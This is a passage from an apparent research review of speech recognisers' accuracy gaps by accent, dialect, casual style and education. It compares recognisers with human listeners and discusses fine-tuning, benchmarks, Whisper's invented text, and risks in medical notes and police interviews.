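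The researchers then ran recognisers on the same sentences, which came from the TIMIT collection and were divided into three groups by how common their words were. The word error rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Listener or recogniser | Common words | Less common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian students | 17.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Audio from Indian speakers, TIMIT text | 29.7 | 21.1 | 28.5 |
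| LibriSpeech audio and text | 13.2 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| LibriSpeech audio, LibriSpeech and TIMIT text | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.0 |

The recogniser with an acoustic model trained on Indian speech had error rates broadly similar to the Indian students'. The one trained on American audio and suitable text did far better, so the words could clearly be recovered from the recordings. This reverses the usual accent gap, with American speakers as the unfamiliar group. But the recognisers differed in more than accent, since the Indian collection had about 275 hours from 81 speakers, while LibriSpeech has nearly 1,000 hours from many more people. The students also typed their answers, so spelling mistakes may have raised their WER.

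Different groups of listeners can also get different scores on identical recordings. In *Where does a ‘foreign’ accent matter?*, about 1,700 people in Germany, Singapore and Spain wrote down the first 11 or 12 words of recordings in British, American and Dutch-accented English. Germans averaged 7.5 correct words, Singaporeans 6.8 and Spaniards 6.1. The speaker's accent made little difference. The groups probably differed in their command of English as well as in which accents they knew, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with an accent.

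*Adaptation to Social-Linguistic Associations in Audio-Visual Speech* tested listeners who could both see and hear a speaker. They adapted to a second-language accent when the speaker appeared to be Asian, which matched the local stereotype, but not when the speaker appeared to be white. A measure of intelligibility can therefore partly reflect listeners' expectations about the speaker.

This evidence counters the argument that the recognisers' errors are excusable because the court reporters also made errors, but it doesn't show that listeners familiar with the speech would understand all of it.

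### Speech that is hard for everyone

Some speech is harder for both people and machines to understand. In the American sentences, rare words raised the error rates of both the students and the best recogniser. Even linguists could not make out some stretches of the Bradford and Leicester recordings, although the sound quality is good.

Illness can have the same effect. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* describes a small trial with stroke patients who had dysarthria, a loss of control over the speech muscles. For one patient, the recogniser did better than most of the untrained listeners. For another, the listeners' error rates on single words varied widely, and the recogniser did worse than all of them on sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, so they may have made the patients seem harder to understand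 than they were.

People also find casual talk harder than formal talk. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that friends leave things unsaid because they share background knowledge that a transcriber doesn't have. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest measurements. It compares IBM's best recogniser with professional transcribers on two sets of American telephone calls, one between strangers and one mostly between friends and relatives.

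The transcribers were native speakers of American English. Three of them worked separately, and a fourth checked their work. The three played the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. The most accurate of them had a WER of 5.1% on the strangers' calls and 6.8% on the calls between friends and relatives. On the same two sets of calls, the recogniser's WER rose from 5.5% to 10.3%.

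Some of the errors were very similar. On the calls between friends and relatives, the best transcriber mixed up "was" and "is" 30 times and the recogniser 29 times. Both words are short and unstressed, and either can often fit in the same place, so the audio may not have contained enough information to tell them apart. But the recogniser left out "I" and "it" 46 times each, while the transcriber left out "I" 20 times and "it" 15 times.

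The recogniser had also been trained on far more calls between strangers than calls between friends and relatives, which made up only 15 of its roughly 1,975 hours of training audio. Of the 40 people in the test calls between strangers, 36 also appeared in the training recordings. Saon and colleagues think both advantages helped make the recogniser's WER rise more steeply than the transcribers'.

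Less educated people might speak more casually in interviews, or more formally if the interviewer makes them nervous. If casual speech caused part of the gap in recognition accuracy between education levels, some of that part would come from speech that human listeners also find hard to understand.

### Splitting a gap between people and the recogniser

The calls suggest a way to estimate how much of a gap is due to brittleness. Researchers can play the same recordings to people and to a recogniser, and compare how much each one's error rate rises on the harder speech:

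shared part ≤ (listeners' error on harder speech − listeners' error on easier speech) / (recogniser's error on harder speech − recogniser's error on easier speech)

In an invented example, listeners who know a dialect miss 5% of words in the standard variety and 8% in the dialect, while a recogniser's WER rises from 10% to 30%. The listeners' errors rise by 3 points and the recogniser's by 20, so at most 3 of the 20 points (15%) reflect difficulty that the recogniser shares with people, and at least 17 are specific to the recogniser.

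The 3 points are a maximum because some of the listeners' extra errors may have causes that don't affect the recogniser, such as tiredness or forgetting. But the calculation assumes that a given difficulty adds no more points to the recogniser's error rate than to the listeners', which could be wrong for a recogniser that already makes twice as many errors on easy speech. If difficulty multiplies errors instead, the listeners' rise from 5% to 8% is a factor of 1.6, and the same factor would take the recogniser from 10% to 16%. The shared part would then be 6 of the 20 points, leaving 14.

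The choice of listeners affects the answer more. If the listeners had never heard the dialect and missed 20% of its words, their rise in errors would be 15 points, and the same recogniser would look far less brittle.

*ASR dictation program accuracy* (McCrocklin, Humaidan and Edalatishams, 2019) describes an early comparison of this kind, which Derwing, Munro and Carbonaro made in 2000 using second-language accents. Ten native English speakers, ten Spanish-speaking learners and ten Chinese-speaking learners read 60 sentences to the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Human listeners understood almost all of the native speakers' words and 95% of the learners'. Dragon got 90% right for native speakers but 71% to 72% for learners.

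The learners' accents lowered human listeners' accuracy by about 5 points and Dragon's by 18 or 19, so at least two-thirds of Dragon's drop came from the software itself. Everyone read the same sentences, so differences in wording didn't contribute. McCrocklin and colleagues reused sentences from that study with ten native speakers and 20 advanced learners. Google's dictation correctly transcribed 92% of the words it attempted for the native speakers and 89% for the learners. The study had no human listeners, and Google often stopped transcribing partway through, which left about a fifth of the words out of the count. Still, the gap was much smaller than Dragon's, so it is unlikely that the learners' speech had limited Dragon.

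The newest comparison is about noise instead of accent. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested three groups of Saudi listeners and two recognisers on 40 sentences in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and broadcasting. The sentences were mixed with recorded noise from passengers boarding an aircraft, at four levels. Listeners could replay a sentence as often as they liked before repeating it aloud, which gave them something like a recogniser's access to the whole recording.

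From the quietest to the noisiest condition, the error rate rose from 5% to 40% for 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing, and from 6% to 45% for Whisper. It rose only from 2% to 15% for ten blind listeners, but from 20% to 75% for ten people with hearing loss. The exact values are doubtful because the paper separately reports much lower error rates for questions and commands in the noisiest condition, but there too Whisper's error rate is close to that of the sighted listeners.

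The table applies the calculation to these studies. All figures are in percentage points, and those for Dragon are approximate.

| Change in the speech | Rise in people's errors | Rise in recogniser's errors | Largest shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers to learners (Dragon, 2000) | 5 | 18–19 | about a quarter |
| Strangers to friends and relatives (IBM, 2017) | 1.7 | 4.8 | about a third |
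| Quiet to very noisy (Whisper, 2026) | 35 | 39 | about nine-tenths |

Noise was nearly as hard for people as for Whisper, but second-language accents and casual style were much harder for the recognisers than for people. One would expect this pattern if recognisers are brittle towards unfamiliar ways of speaking. But the studies used recognisers from three different decades, so part of the difference may come from improvements in the technology. Aldholmi cites a recent English study in which Whisper large-v3 did better than native listeners in most kinds of noise and equalled them in recorded pub noise.

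The noise result also depends on which listeners Whisper is compared with. Blind listeners' errors rose by 13 points, so they would share only a third of Whisper's loss. Their scores show that it was possible to make out much more of each sentence than most people did.

Careless transcribers can also distort the calculation. Before IBM's test, Microsoft researchers measured human error on the same telephone calls at 5.9% for strangers and 11.3% for friends and relatives. Their recogniser's error rates were almost the same, at 5.8% and 11%. By those figures, human error rose as much as the recogniser's, so there would be no sign of brittleness. With IBM's more careful transcribers, the rise in human error matches at most a third of the recogniser's rise. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

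Human transcribers disagree even on fairly easy recordings. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that two people who transcribed the same clips of American religious radio differed by 2.57%, while a recogniser differed from the human transcripts by 5.14%. Differences of one or two percentage points between groups of speakers are therefore too small to interpret without several transcribers per recording.

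### The missing test for education

None of these comparisons groups speakers by education. The closest ones involve African American English, where the recognisers got 35% of words wrong and the court reporters got 17%. The difference doesn't measure how brittle the models are, because the best evidence about recognisers and the best evidence about listeners come from different recordings.

Model brittleness still better explains most of the accuracy gap for African American English. The recognisers failed on phrases they handled well for other speakers, and linguists who knew the variety could transcribe nearly all of it. The argument is incomplete for education, because nobody in these studies checked whether familiar listeners understand less educated speakers as well as they understand graduates. They very probably do in ordinary conversation, since people with little schooling talk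 to their families and colleagues all day without much trouble. But unlike a recogniser or a hired transcriber, those listeners can ask someone to repeat a word and already know what the conversation is about.

Researchers could start with the 206 matched phrases without making new recordings, because Koenecke and colleagues published their data and CORAAL lists its speakers' schooling. They could play the phrases to people from the speakers' home communities and to people from elsewhere. There may be too few phrases to compare education levels precisely, but the results would show whether listeners from the home communities also make more errors on the phrases that the recognisers got wrong. The Spanish PRESEEA interviews would allow a larger test.

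The listeners' education would also matter. Nearly all of Aldholmi's listeners were students or graduates, and Singh's were undergraduates. Graduates might be less familiar with the vocabulary and grammar of people who left school early, so using only graduates could make the shared part of the gap look too large. Listeners from the same city as the speakers, with the same range of schooling, would give a fairer estimate.

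## Have newer models and different training data closed the gap?

Speech recognisers have improved, but the accuracy gaps between groups of speakers have not reliably closed. Developers have tried training on more data of every kind, training on speech from the speakers and styles missing from earlier training data, and building recognisers on large language models. None of the studies below compares speakers by education; they compare accents, dialects, ethnic groups and kinds of speech.

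If training mismatch causes the gap, each remedy should fix a different part of it. A bigger collection contains more hours of dialect and casual talk even if their share stays the same, so gaps should shrink slowly as collections grow. Adding speech from speakers missing from the training data should help more per hour, but mainly with speech like the added recordings. A large language model was trained on far more text than any set of transcripts contains, so it should help with unfamiliar words and grammar. But it can't supply information about how a dialect vowel sounds, and it could increase errors by favouring standard wording.

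### Sixteen systems over four years

The longest comparison is *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at the University of Toronto. They tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the recognisers' developers had not used in their own tests. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language and read sentences aloud, although one set has readers with regional accents from Britain and Ireland. In each set, the researchers compared mainstream US English or standard southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER.

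Averaged over the whole period, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish readers to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented readers of *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One of these was the British and Irish set, where the gap then widened with each of the latest releases and returned to its average of about 9 points. Some of the newest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

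The figure for unscripted speech is not very reliable. The dataset has 22 second-language speakers describing a story told in pictures but no native speakers, so one of the researchers recorded a single description to represent mainstream US English. A researcher recording a sample for their own speech recognition study may well speak more clearly than most people.

Some accents also got much worse transcripts from a later system than from an earlier one. The largest drop came with MMS, which Meta released in 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one list of short sentences, its WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper. To see which accents suffer most from such reversals, the researchers calculated:

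mean degradation = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over all pairs of systems in which the later WER is higher

On the same sentences, the mean degradation was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 points for mainstream US speakers. The minority accent had greater degradation in all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

However, a different company built MMS for a different purpose than Whisper, and nobody using Whisper had to switch to it. The comparison therefore shows that progress in the field doesn't automatically reach every accent, but it doesn't show that people's transcripts got worse. Measuring drops in accuracy by percentage points also makes them look larger for groups that started with a high WER. For example, a 50% relative increase in WER adds 2 points for a group that starts at 4% and 10 points for a group that starts at 20%.

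### Benchmarks as a language policy

Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. Benchmarks work partly like regression tests, which check that a new version of software hasn't broken something that used to work. A developer who adds hundreds of languages will notice any loss of accuracy on mainstream US English, because the standard benchmarks always include it, but may have no test that would reveal a loss for Nkore speakers.

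The developers' technical reports support this description. Of the 61 benchmark results that the researchers counted in them, only 12 came from datasets chosen with some attention to accents, and four of the ten model families had no results from such datasets. Even on a varied benchmark, an average can hide poor accuracy for some accents. Meta tested MMS on Common Voice across all its languages at once, so minority accents of English could barely affect the average.

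The researchers call this an implicit language policy because developers who keep choosing similar benchmarks end up prioritizing mainstream US English, even though nobody decided that they should. The study's results lend this argument some support. Accuracy was more stable for mainstream speakers even though developers hadn't tested on any of the eight sets, possibly because tests on other recordings had protected it. But developers also train on far more mainstream US English than on other varieties, which could produce the same stability even without the benchmarks. A better test would be whether accuracy for an accent becomes more stable once developers start testing on it.

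Benchmarks are already becoming more varied. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test suite covering more than 200 languages, accents and dialects, and the Open ASR Leaderboard has recently added Egyptian and Nigerian English. These additions will help only if developers look at the separate results before they release a system. Developers also rarely have test results by education level, so they could unknowingly release a system that does worse for people who left school early.

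### Recognisers built on large language models

Ginjala and colleagues, whose Fair-Speech results by income appear earlier, asked whether large language models make recognisers fairer or more biased. They compared the same nine recognisers by type of language model: none, one learned from the training transcripts, or a large one. The WERs below, in percent, come from Fair-Speech for Black and white speakers and from Common Voice for accents.

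| Recogniser | Language model | Black | White | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | None | 41.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 16.4 |
| Whisper small | From transcripts | 18.6 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| Whisper medium | From transcripts | 12.4 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | From transcripts | 10.2 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Large | 11.0 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
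| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Large | 8.5 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Large | 11.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | Large | 13.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | Large | 12.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 10.6 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with all nine recognisers. Ginjala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large language models do not amplify racial bias. They measured bias by dividing the highest group WER by the lowest, which gave 2.3 for Granite-Speech 8B and between 3.1 and 4.0 for the three versions of Whisper.

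Four of the five recognisers with a large language model had a lower WER than Whisper large-v3 for white speakers, who already had better transcripts, but only one did for Black speakers. That one, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had the lowest WER of all for Black speakers, though this was still three times its WER for white speakers.

The results for accents are more encouraging. The gap between Indian and US accents was 1.4 to 3.6 points for recognisers with a large language model, compared with 4.4 to 11.5 points for Whisper. Whisper's largest version did worse on Indian accents than its smallest, mainly because it added words that nobody had said. These insertions made up half of its errors on Indian accents and equalled 9.6% of the words in the reference transcripts, compared with about 1% for US accents. None of the five newer recognisers had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the Indian-accented recordings.

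Of the 495 words that Whisper large-v3 inserted, 43% came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. Another 48% were mostly small words that filled out the grammar, and the other 9% changed the content. For example, Whisper turned advice to "just grow sea monkeys" into "just go and see what happens".

Silence can trigger such errors too. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the clip, the WER of Whisper small roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. The silence was artificial, but the result suggests that natural pauses might also cause errors when Whisper transcribes hesitant speakers.

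These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the language model, because the nine recognisers also differ in their training data. The researchers think that how a recogniser compresses audio matters more than the size of its language model, although they base this on a few models from different companies. The recordings are all read or prompted speech, so the study doesn't test how a large language model handles dialect grammar in conversation, where a preference for standard wording would matter most. The language models may also have seen some of the Common Voice sentences during training, since many come from Wikipedia.

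### Training on ten Bengali dialects

Adding the kinds of speech missing from the training data is a more direct remedy. For *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded 394 people from ten regions of Bangladesh, mostly speaking spontaneously about subjects such as family, religion and sport. Transcribing the 78 hours of audio took 34 annotators 14 months.

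Existing recognisers did very badly on these recordings. Google's had an average WER of 103%. The best was Tugstugi, a version of Whisper that had won a competition on standard Bengali, which still averaged 81%. Fine-tuning it on the new recordings reduced this to 70%. Results varied widely by region. WER fell from 49% to 36% in Tangail but only from 93% to 85% in Chittagong. Tangail's dialect is much closer to standard Bengali, judging by its vocabulary. In the test recordings, 23% of the words from Tangail were missing from a collection of standard Bengali, compared with 63% of those from Chittagong.

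The researchers also checked about 50 dialect words from each region by hand. Before fine-tuning, Tugstugi transcribed 1% to 9% of them correctly. It often output nothing, or a standard word that sounded similar. In Barishal, for instance, "bairaiya" became "baire", the standard word for "outside". Fine-tuning raised the share of correct words to between 16% and 53%, but "bairaiya" was still transcribed as "baire".

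Some of the remaining errors were near misses. A speaker from Kishoreganj said "duinnar", a local form of the word for "world". Tugstugi transcribed it as the standard "duniyay" before fine-tuning and as "duinner" afterwards, which is closer but still counts as wrong. The error rate for individual characters fell by about 31%, while WER fell by only 14%, so the fine-tuned version was probably getting closer to many words without matching the transcribers' spelling. WER is a harsh measure for a dialect with no agreed spelling because it requires an exact match.

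Results elsewhere are also mixed. In *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications* (2024), fine-tuning for Swiss German cut WER from 22.4% to 12.1% on a test in which people said identical sentences in seven dialects, and made the differences between the dialects much smaller. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), which covers two Scottish dialects, fine-tuning helped when the test speech resembled the new training speech, but every version still did worse on Scottish speech than on the comparison recordings. Fine-tuning also made the recogniser worse at using context in some cases.

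### Getting Whisper out of the studio

How developers add new speech can matter as much as which speech they add. Juvekar and colleagues fine-tuned IndicWhisper, the recogniser they had described as having "studio-bias", on spontaneous Malayalam alone. Its WER fell from 66% to 42% on spontaneous speech, but rose from 32% to 43% on broadcast news and from 47% to 51% on read speech with added noise.

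They got a better balance by returning to OpenAI's original Whisper and training it on studio, broadcast and spontaneous recordings together. As in Hindi, the results depended heavily on the size of the training steps, meaning how far each one changes the network's internal numbers. Using the same recordings, overall WER in Malayalam was 40.4% with large steps and 77.8% with small ones. Developers usually choose small steps to preserve what the network has already learned. But the original Whisper could hardly write Malayalam, and small steps seem to have changed it too little.

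Their best recipe for Malayalam was to train first on spontaneous speech with the largest steps, then on broadcasts with smaller steps, and finally on equal amounts of studio and spontaneous speech with very small steps. This reduced WER on spontaneous speech from 50.3% to 46.2% but raised it on studio reading from 27.3% to 31.7%. In Hindi, mixing all the data from the start worked better than training in stages. The team has no firm explanation for the difference between the two languages.

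The gap in word error rate (WER) between spontaneous speech and studio reading in Malayalam was 33 points with IndicWhisper and 14.5 points with the three-stage recipe. Better training removed more than half of the gap, but a WER of 46% is still too high for most uses.

### Conversations that never took place

Recording and transcribing real conversations is expensive, so some researchers generate them artificially. Gedeon and Mihajlik (2026), in *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened*, did this for Hungarian. A large language model generated a topic and a set of participants, each with an age, gender, occupation and role in the conversation, and then wrote the dialogue. A speech synthesiser read out each turn in a voice copied from a real person of the same gender and a similar age. A program then joined the turns, with pauses and overlaps like those in real conversations.

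The researchers trained a recogniser on different mixtures and tested it on real conversations between people not in the training recordings. The scores are a form of word error rate (WER) for recordings with several speakers.

| Training data | WER |
|---|---|
| 67 hours of real conversation | 20.4% |
| The same, plus 427 hours of invented conversation | 16.7% |
| The same, plus 209 hours of real utterances rearranged into new conversations | 15.4% |
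| 2,700 hours of other Hungarian speech, largely monologues and broadcasts | 16.3% |

With 67 hours of real conversation and 636 hours of artificial conversation, the recogniser did slightly better than one trained on 2,700 hours of real speech. The comparison favours the smaller collection, because its 67 real hours came from the same project as the test. Even so, this is good evidence that a close match between training and test speech can make up for having much less data. Using the language models that wrote the 427 hours cost less than $20. Adding another 85 hours from a fifth language model brought no further improvement.

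The study doesn't test dialect or education, and the method could easily miss both. A language model trained on little dialect will probably write dialogue in the standard variety. The invented participants had occupations, which may have influenced what they said, but the program chose their voices only by age and gender. A farm worker and a professor of the same age and gender could therefore get the same voice.

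### Rural Spanish speakers with little schooling

Research on rural Spanish seems to offer a counterexample, because it reports accurate transcripts across dialects for people one would expect recognisers to struggle with. The recordings come from COSER, a collection of interviews with older people (average age 74) in villages across Spain. According to COSER's description, the project looks for speakers with less education. They attended a few years of primary school, where they say they learned to read, write and do basic arithmetic, and many are illiterate.

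San Martín, Heras and colleagues, in *Is ASR the right tool for the construction of Spoken Corpus Linguistics*, ran several recognisers on 226 of these interviews. The largest version of Whisper did best, but its average WER was still 29.2%, while Seamless averaged 63%. Whisper's transcripts were accurate only in the sense that correcting them is quicker than transcribing from scratch.

The evidence that dialect makes no difference is also limited. Average WER ranged from 19% in the province of Barcelona to 84% in Ourense, the only significant difference between provinces. Most provinces had between four and six interviews, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Ourense's four interviews varied enormously, so its average may reflect one or two transcripts that failed completely. San Martín and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. It also included no city dwellers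 or graduates, so even if WER were much the same in every region, it could still be much higher than for educated speakers of standard Spanish.

Some of the errors occur because Whisper tidies up speech. It changed "matao" to "matado" ("killed") and "pa" to "para" ("for"), and it left out repeated and unfinished words. The researchers call the result "a posh transcription". It would suit someone who only needs the content, but the purpose of COSER is to record how people speak.

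López and Luque (2026), in *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026*, found a large gap in accuracy between recordings of rural speakers and a general Spanish test. They fine-tuned six recognisers on about 30 hours of the interviews and tested them on three other recordings. The table shows the WERs, in percent, for the three recognisers with a published score on the general test.

| Recogniser | General Spanish | Rural, before fine-tuning | Rural, after fine-tuning |
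|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T-v2 | 9.1 | 46.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 10.0 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 12.5 | 35.6 | 26.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the three rank in the opposite order on rural speech. López and Luque reached 22.2% on the challenge's official test by combining seven fine-tuned systems through a vote on each word.

The difference between the general and rural columns does not isolate the effect of schooling, because the villagers are old, many interviews have background noise and people talking over one another, and some speakers switch into Catalan, Galician or Basque.

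Results also depend heavily on scoring. Counting punctuation and capitalization differences as errors raises Voxtral's rural WER from 35.6% to 49.2%. This may partly explain why Adsuar Ávila, who trained Whisper on COSER interviews, reported a best WER of 63.5%, more than twice San Martín and colleagues' figure without any training. Adsuar Ávila attributes some of the errors to poor audio. Poorly aligned transcripts and audio could be another cause, since Herrera Alarcón (2025), who prepared new training and test sets from the collection, stresses that people still need to check the existing segments.

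Even after fine-tuning, recognisers' transcripts of COSER speakers with little schooling can have a WER above 20%. Without comparable interviews with graduates, nobody can tell how much of that error is related to education, or whether recognisers work equally well for both groups.

### What gains from fine-tuning prove

In Sylhet, fine-tuning raised the share of dialect words that Tugstugi got right on new speakers from 9% to 53%. The audio was the same before and after, so the original version must have missed many of these words because of its training, not because the speakers were impossible to understand.

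The Malayalam experiments support the same conclusion. Juvekar and colleagues compared the original Whisper with their retrained versions and found that the encoder's representation of the audio had hardly changed, while the decoder, which writes the text, had changed more. The original model apparently captured the sounds well enough, so retraining mainly had to teach it which words to write. However, Malayalam was almost a new language for Whisper, so this may not apply to a dialect of a language it already transcribes well.

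However, WER can fall without the recogniser identifying more words. A recogniser trained on COSER's transcripts may learn to write "matao" where it used to write "matado", which lowers its WER even if it had already identified the word correctly. Scoring the output against a standardised transcript as well would show how much of the gain is only a change in transcription style.

A gap can also close because the model gets worse at transcribing the speech it used to handle better. When Juvekar and colleagues fine-tuned IndicWhisper on spontaneous Malayalam alone, the 33-point gap between spontaneous speech and broadcast news disappeared, but almost a third of that change came from worse transcripts of the news. Studies that report a narrower gap after fine-tuning should therefore give the error rates for both groups.

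Gains from fine-tuning do not prove that more data would remove the rest of the gap. Tugstugi's 70% WER after fine-tuning could be due to a shortage of training speech, since most regions supplied between four and eight hours, but it could also be due to noise, inconsistent spelling or speech that even local listeners find unclear. The Spanish results suggest a shortage of speakers. López and Luque had only 36 recordings to train on, and error on the training speech kept falling after accuracy on other speakers had stopped improving, which suggests that the network was learning the peculiarities of those recordings.

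Training the same recogniser on 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours of a dialect would help distinguish between these explanations. If WER kept falling towards the error rate of listeners from the region, more data would probably be enough. If it levelled off well above that, developers would need to change something else, such as the training method or the transcripts.

Much of the spontaneous speech that Juvekar and colleagues used comes from IndicVoices, which set quotas for educational background. If its education labels are available for the test speakers, researchers could also check whether retraining Whisper on the added speech helped people with little schooling as much as it helped graduates.

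## Who is harmed by the errors, and how?

Metzger and colleagues found that newer recognisers still make more errors for some accents than for others, but an error does no damage until somebody relies on the transcript. A wrong word in a patient's notes might change a prescription, or a nurse might spot it in seconds. Researchers have counted errors far more often than they have studied how errors affect decisions. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech technology and classed 31 as machine learning or language processing and only 11 as human-computer interaction, the field that studies users. Most research on harm also categorises the affected speakers by accent, ethnicity, language background or disability, not by education.

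### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody said to a transcript. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023. The recordings came from American interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each recording twice and checked by hand those where the two versions differed and contained extra words. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

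The researchers judged 38% of Whisper's invented passages harmful because they described violence, contained made-up facts about people or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. One speaker described how someone called the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts for people with aphasia and 1.2% for people without it. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference. Recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the others, and recordings with a larger share of silence tended to produce more invented text.

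By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had produced inventions still did so. Services from five other companies produced none on the same recordings, but the comparison favoured them because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used longer recordings from the same collection and again found inventions only in Whisper's output. Of the 56 they confirmed, 53 were in transcripts of people with aphasia. These transcripts date from October 2023, before the update.

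Both studies recorded education, and their results conflict. In the first, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 6% lower odds of invented text, though this could easily be due to chance. In the second, people with a postgraduate degree had about 2.5 times the odds of invented text of people who had not been to college. WER across six services was also 2 to 5 percentage points higher for people with at least some college education. These estimates adjust for whether someone had aphasia but not for how severe it was, so they could be misleading if the more educated volunteers had more severe aphasia. They are still among the few direct measurements of education, and they don't support the idea that less educated people get more invented text.

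Newer tests show that the problem persists after the 2023 update and now affects other recognisers too. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recent recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files. Rates in ordinary conversation would be much lower because most of that audio is speech.

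*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers also train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on its tendency to invent text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the network's internal activity differs when it is about to invent text. By adjusting that activity, they cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on their own non-speech clips from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

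### Medical notes and health screening

Doctors already use recognisers on a large scale. A 2024 Associated Press investigation, cited by Mei and colleagues, found that a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits. Recognisers are also known to invent text. In one example from Mei and colleagues' paper, a recogniser invented a mention of the speaker taking "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Such an error would be alarming in a medical record, but this one came from a research interview. These studies did not investigate whether invented text has injured patients, though that is a reasonable fear.

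Errors can also affect a diagnosis. Some researchers are developing software to detect signs of dementia in speech. In a British pilot study, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), the odds of a false alarm were about three times as high for healthy multilingual people as for healthy people who spoke only English. Transcription errors may be only part of the cause, because the software also used what people talked about, such as places and British prime ministers. A similar bias by education is plausible, since schooling affects vocabulary, but the study compared people by language background and doesn't establish one.

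*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an automated follow-up service misses a Somali-speaking patient's warning sign after surgery. Hussein proposes that a serious failure of this kind should stop a service from launching, however good its average accuracy. That seems sensible, because a system with a word error rate of 3% could still get the word "bleeding" wrong. The proposal is untested.

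### Police interviews

A written record of a police interview can influence the whole case, because prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges may all rely on it. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* (Stoykova, Porter and Beka, 2024) explains why police in Norway are interested in speech recognisers. In one study it cites, an experienced transcriber needed about 11 minutes to transcribe three minutes of audio by hand, but only 3.5 to 6.5 minutes to correct the best recogniser's draft. Less accurate drafts need more corrections, so police save less time on speakers who are recognised poorly and may be tempted to check their transcripts less carefully.

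The most dangerous errors change the meaning but still look plausible. The Bradford and Leicester transcripts had roughly three of these a minute. Those transcripts were of casual conversations, and people may speak more clearly to a police officer. But even one such error an hour could matter if it turns "I did" into "I didn't".

In Norway, the interviewee must also confirm and sign the final text. This is a good safeguard for people who read well, but someone who reads with difficulty may sign without noticing a mistake. People with little schooling could therefore be at greater risk even if the recogniser made the same number of errors for everyone. An officer could reduce that risk by playing back the recording while reading the draft aloud. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and none of the research described here has tested it.

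Direct evidence on police interviews is scarce. Stoykova and colleagues know of perhaps one relevant experiment, which used mock interviews and compared speakers by regional accent. It found no significant difference in accuracy between accents, though the errors for non-standard accents may be harder to correct. Human transcribers also make errors, as the Philadelphia court reporters did.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

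The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. The Act sets no maximum word error rate.

The Act's list of high-risk uses in law enforcement does not mention transcription. Stoykova and colleagues therefore argue that recognisers for police interviews count as minimal risk, with no binding accuracy duty under the Act, as long as a human transcriber and the interviewee check the draft. This is a legal interpretation, not a court ruling, and one of the three authors works for the Norwegian police's IT unit. Software that also assessed whether a witness's statement was reliable would fall under the high-risk rules. Police must still follow the ordinary rules of criminal procedure on accurate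 records.

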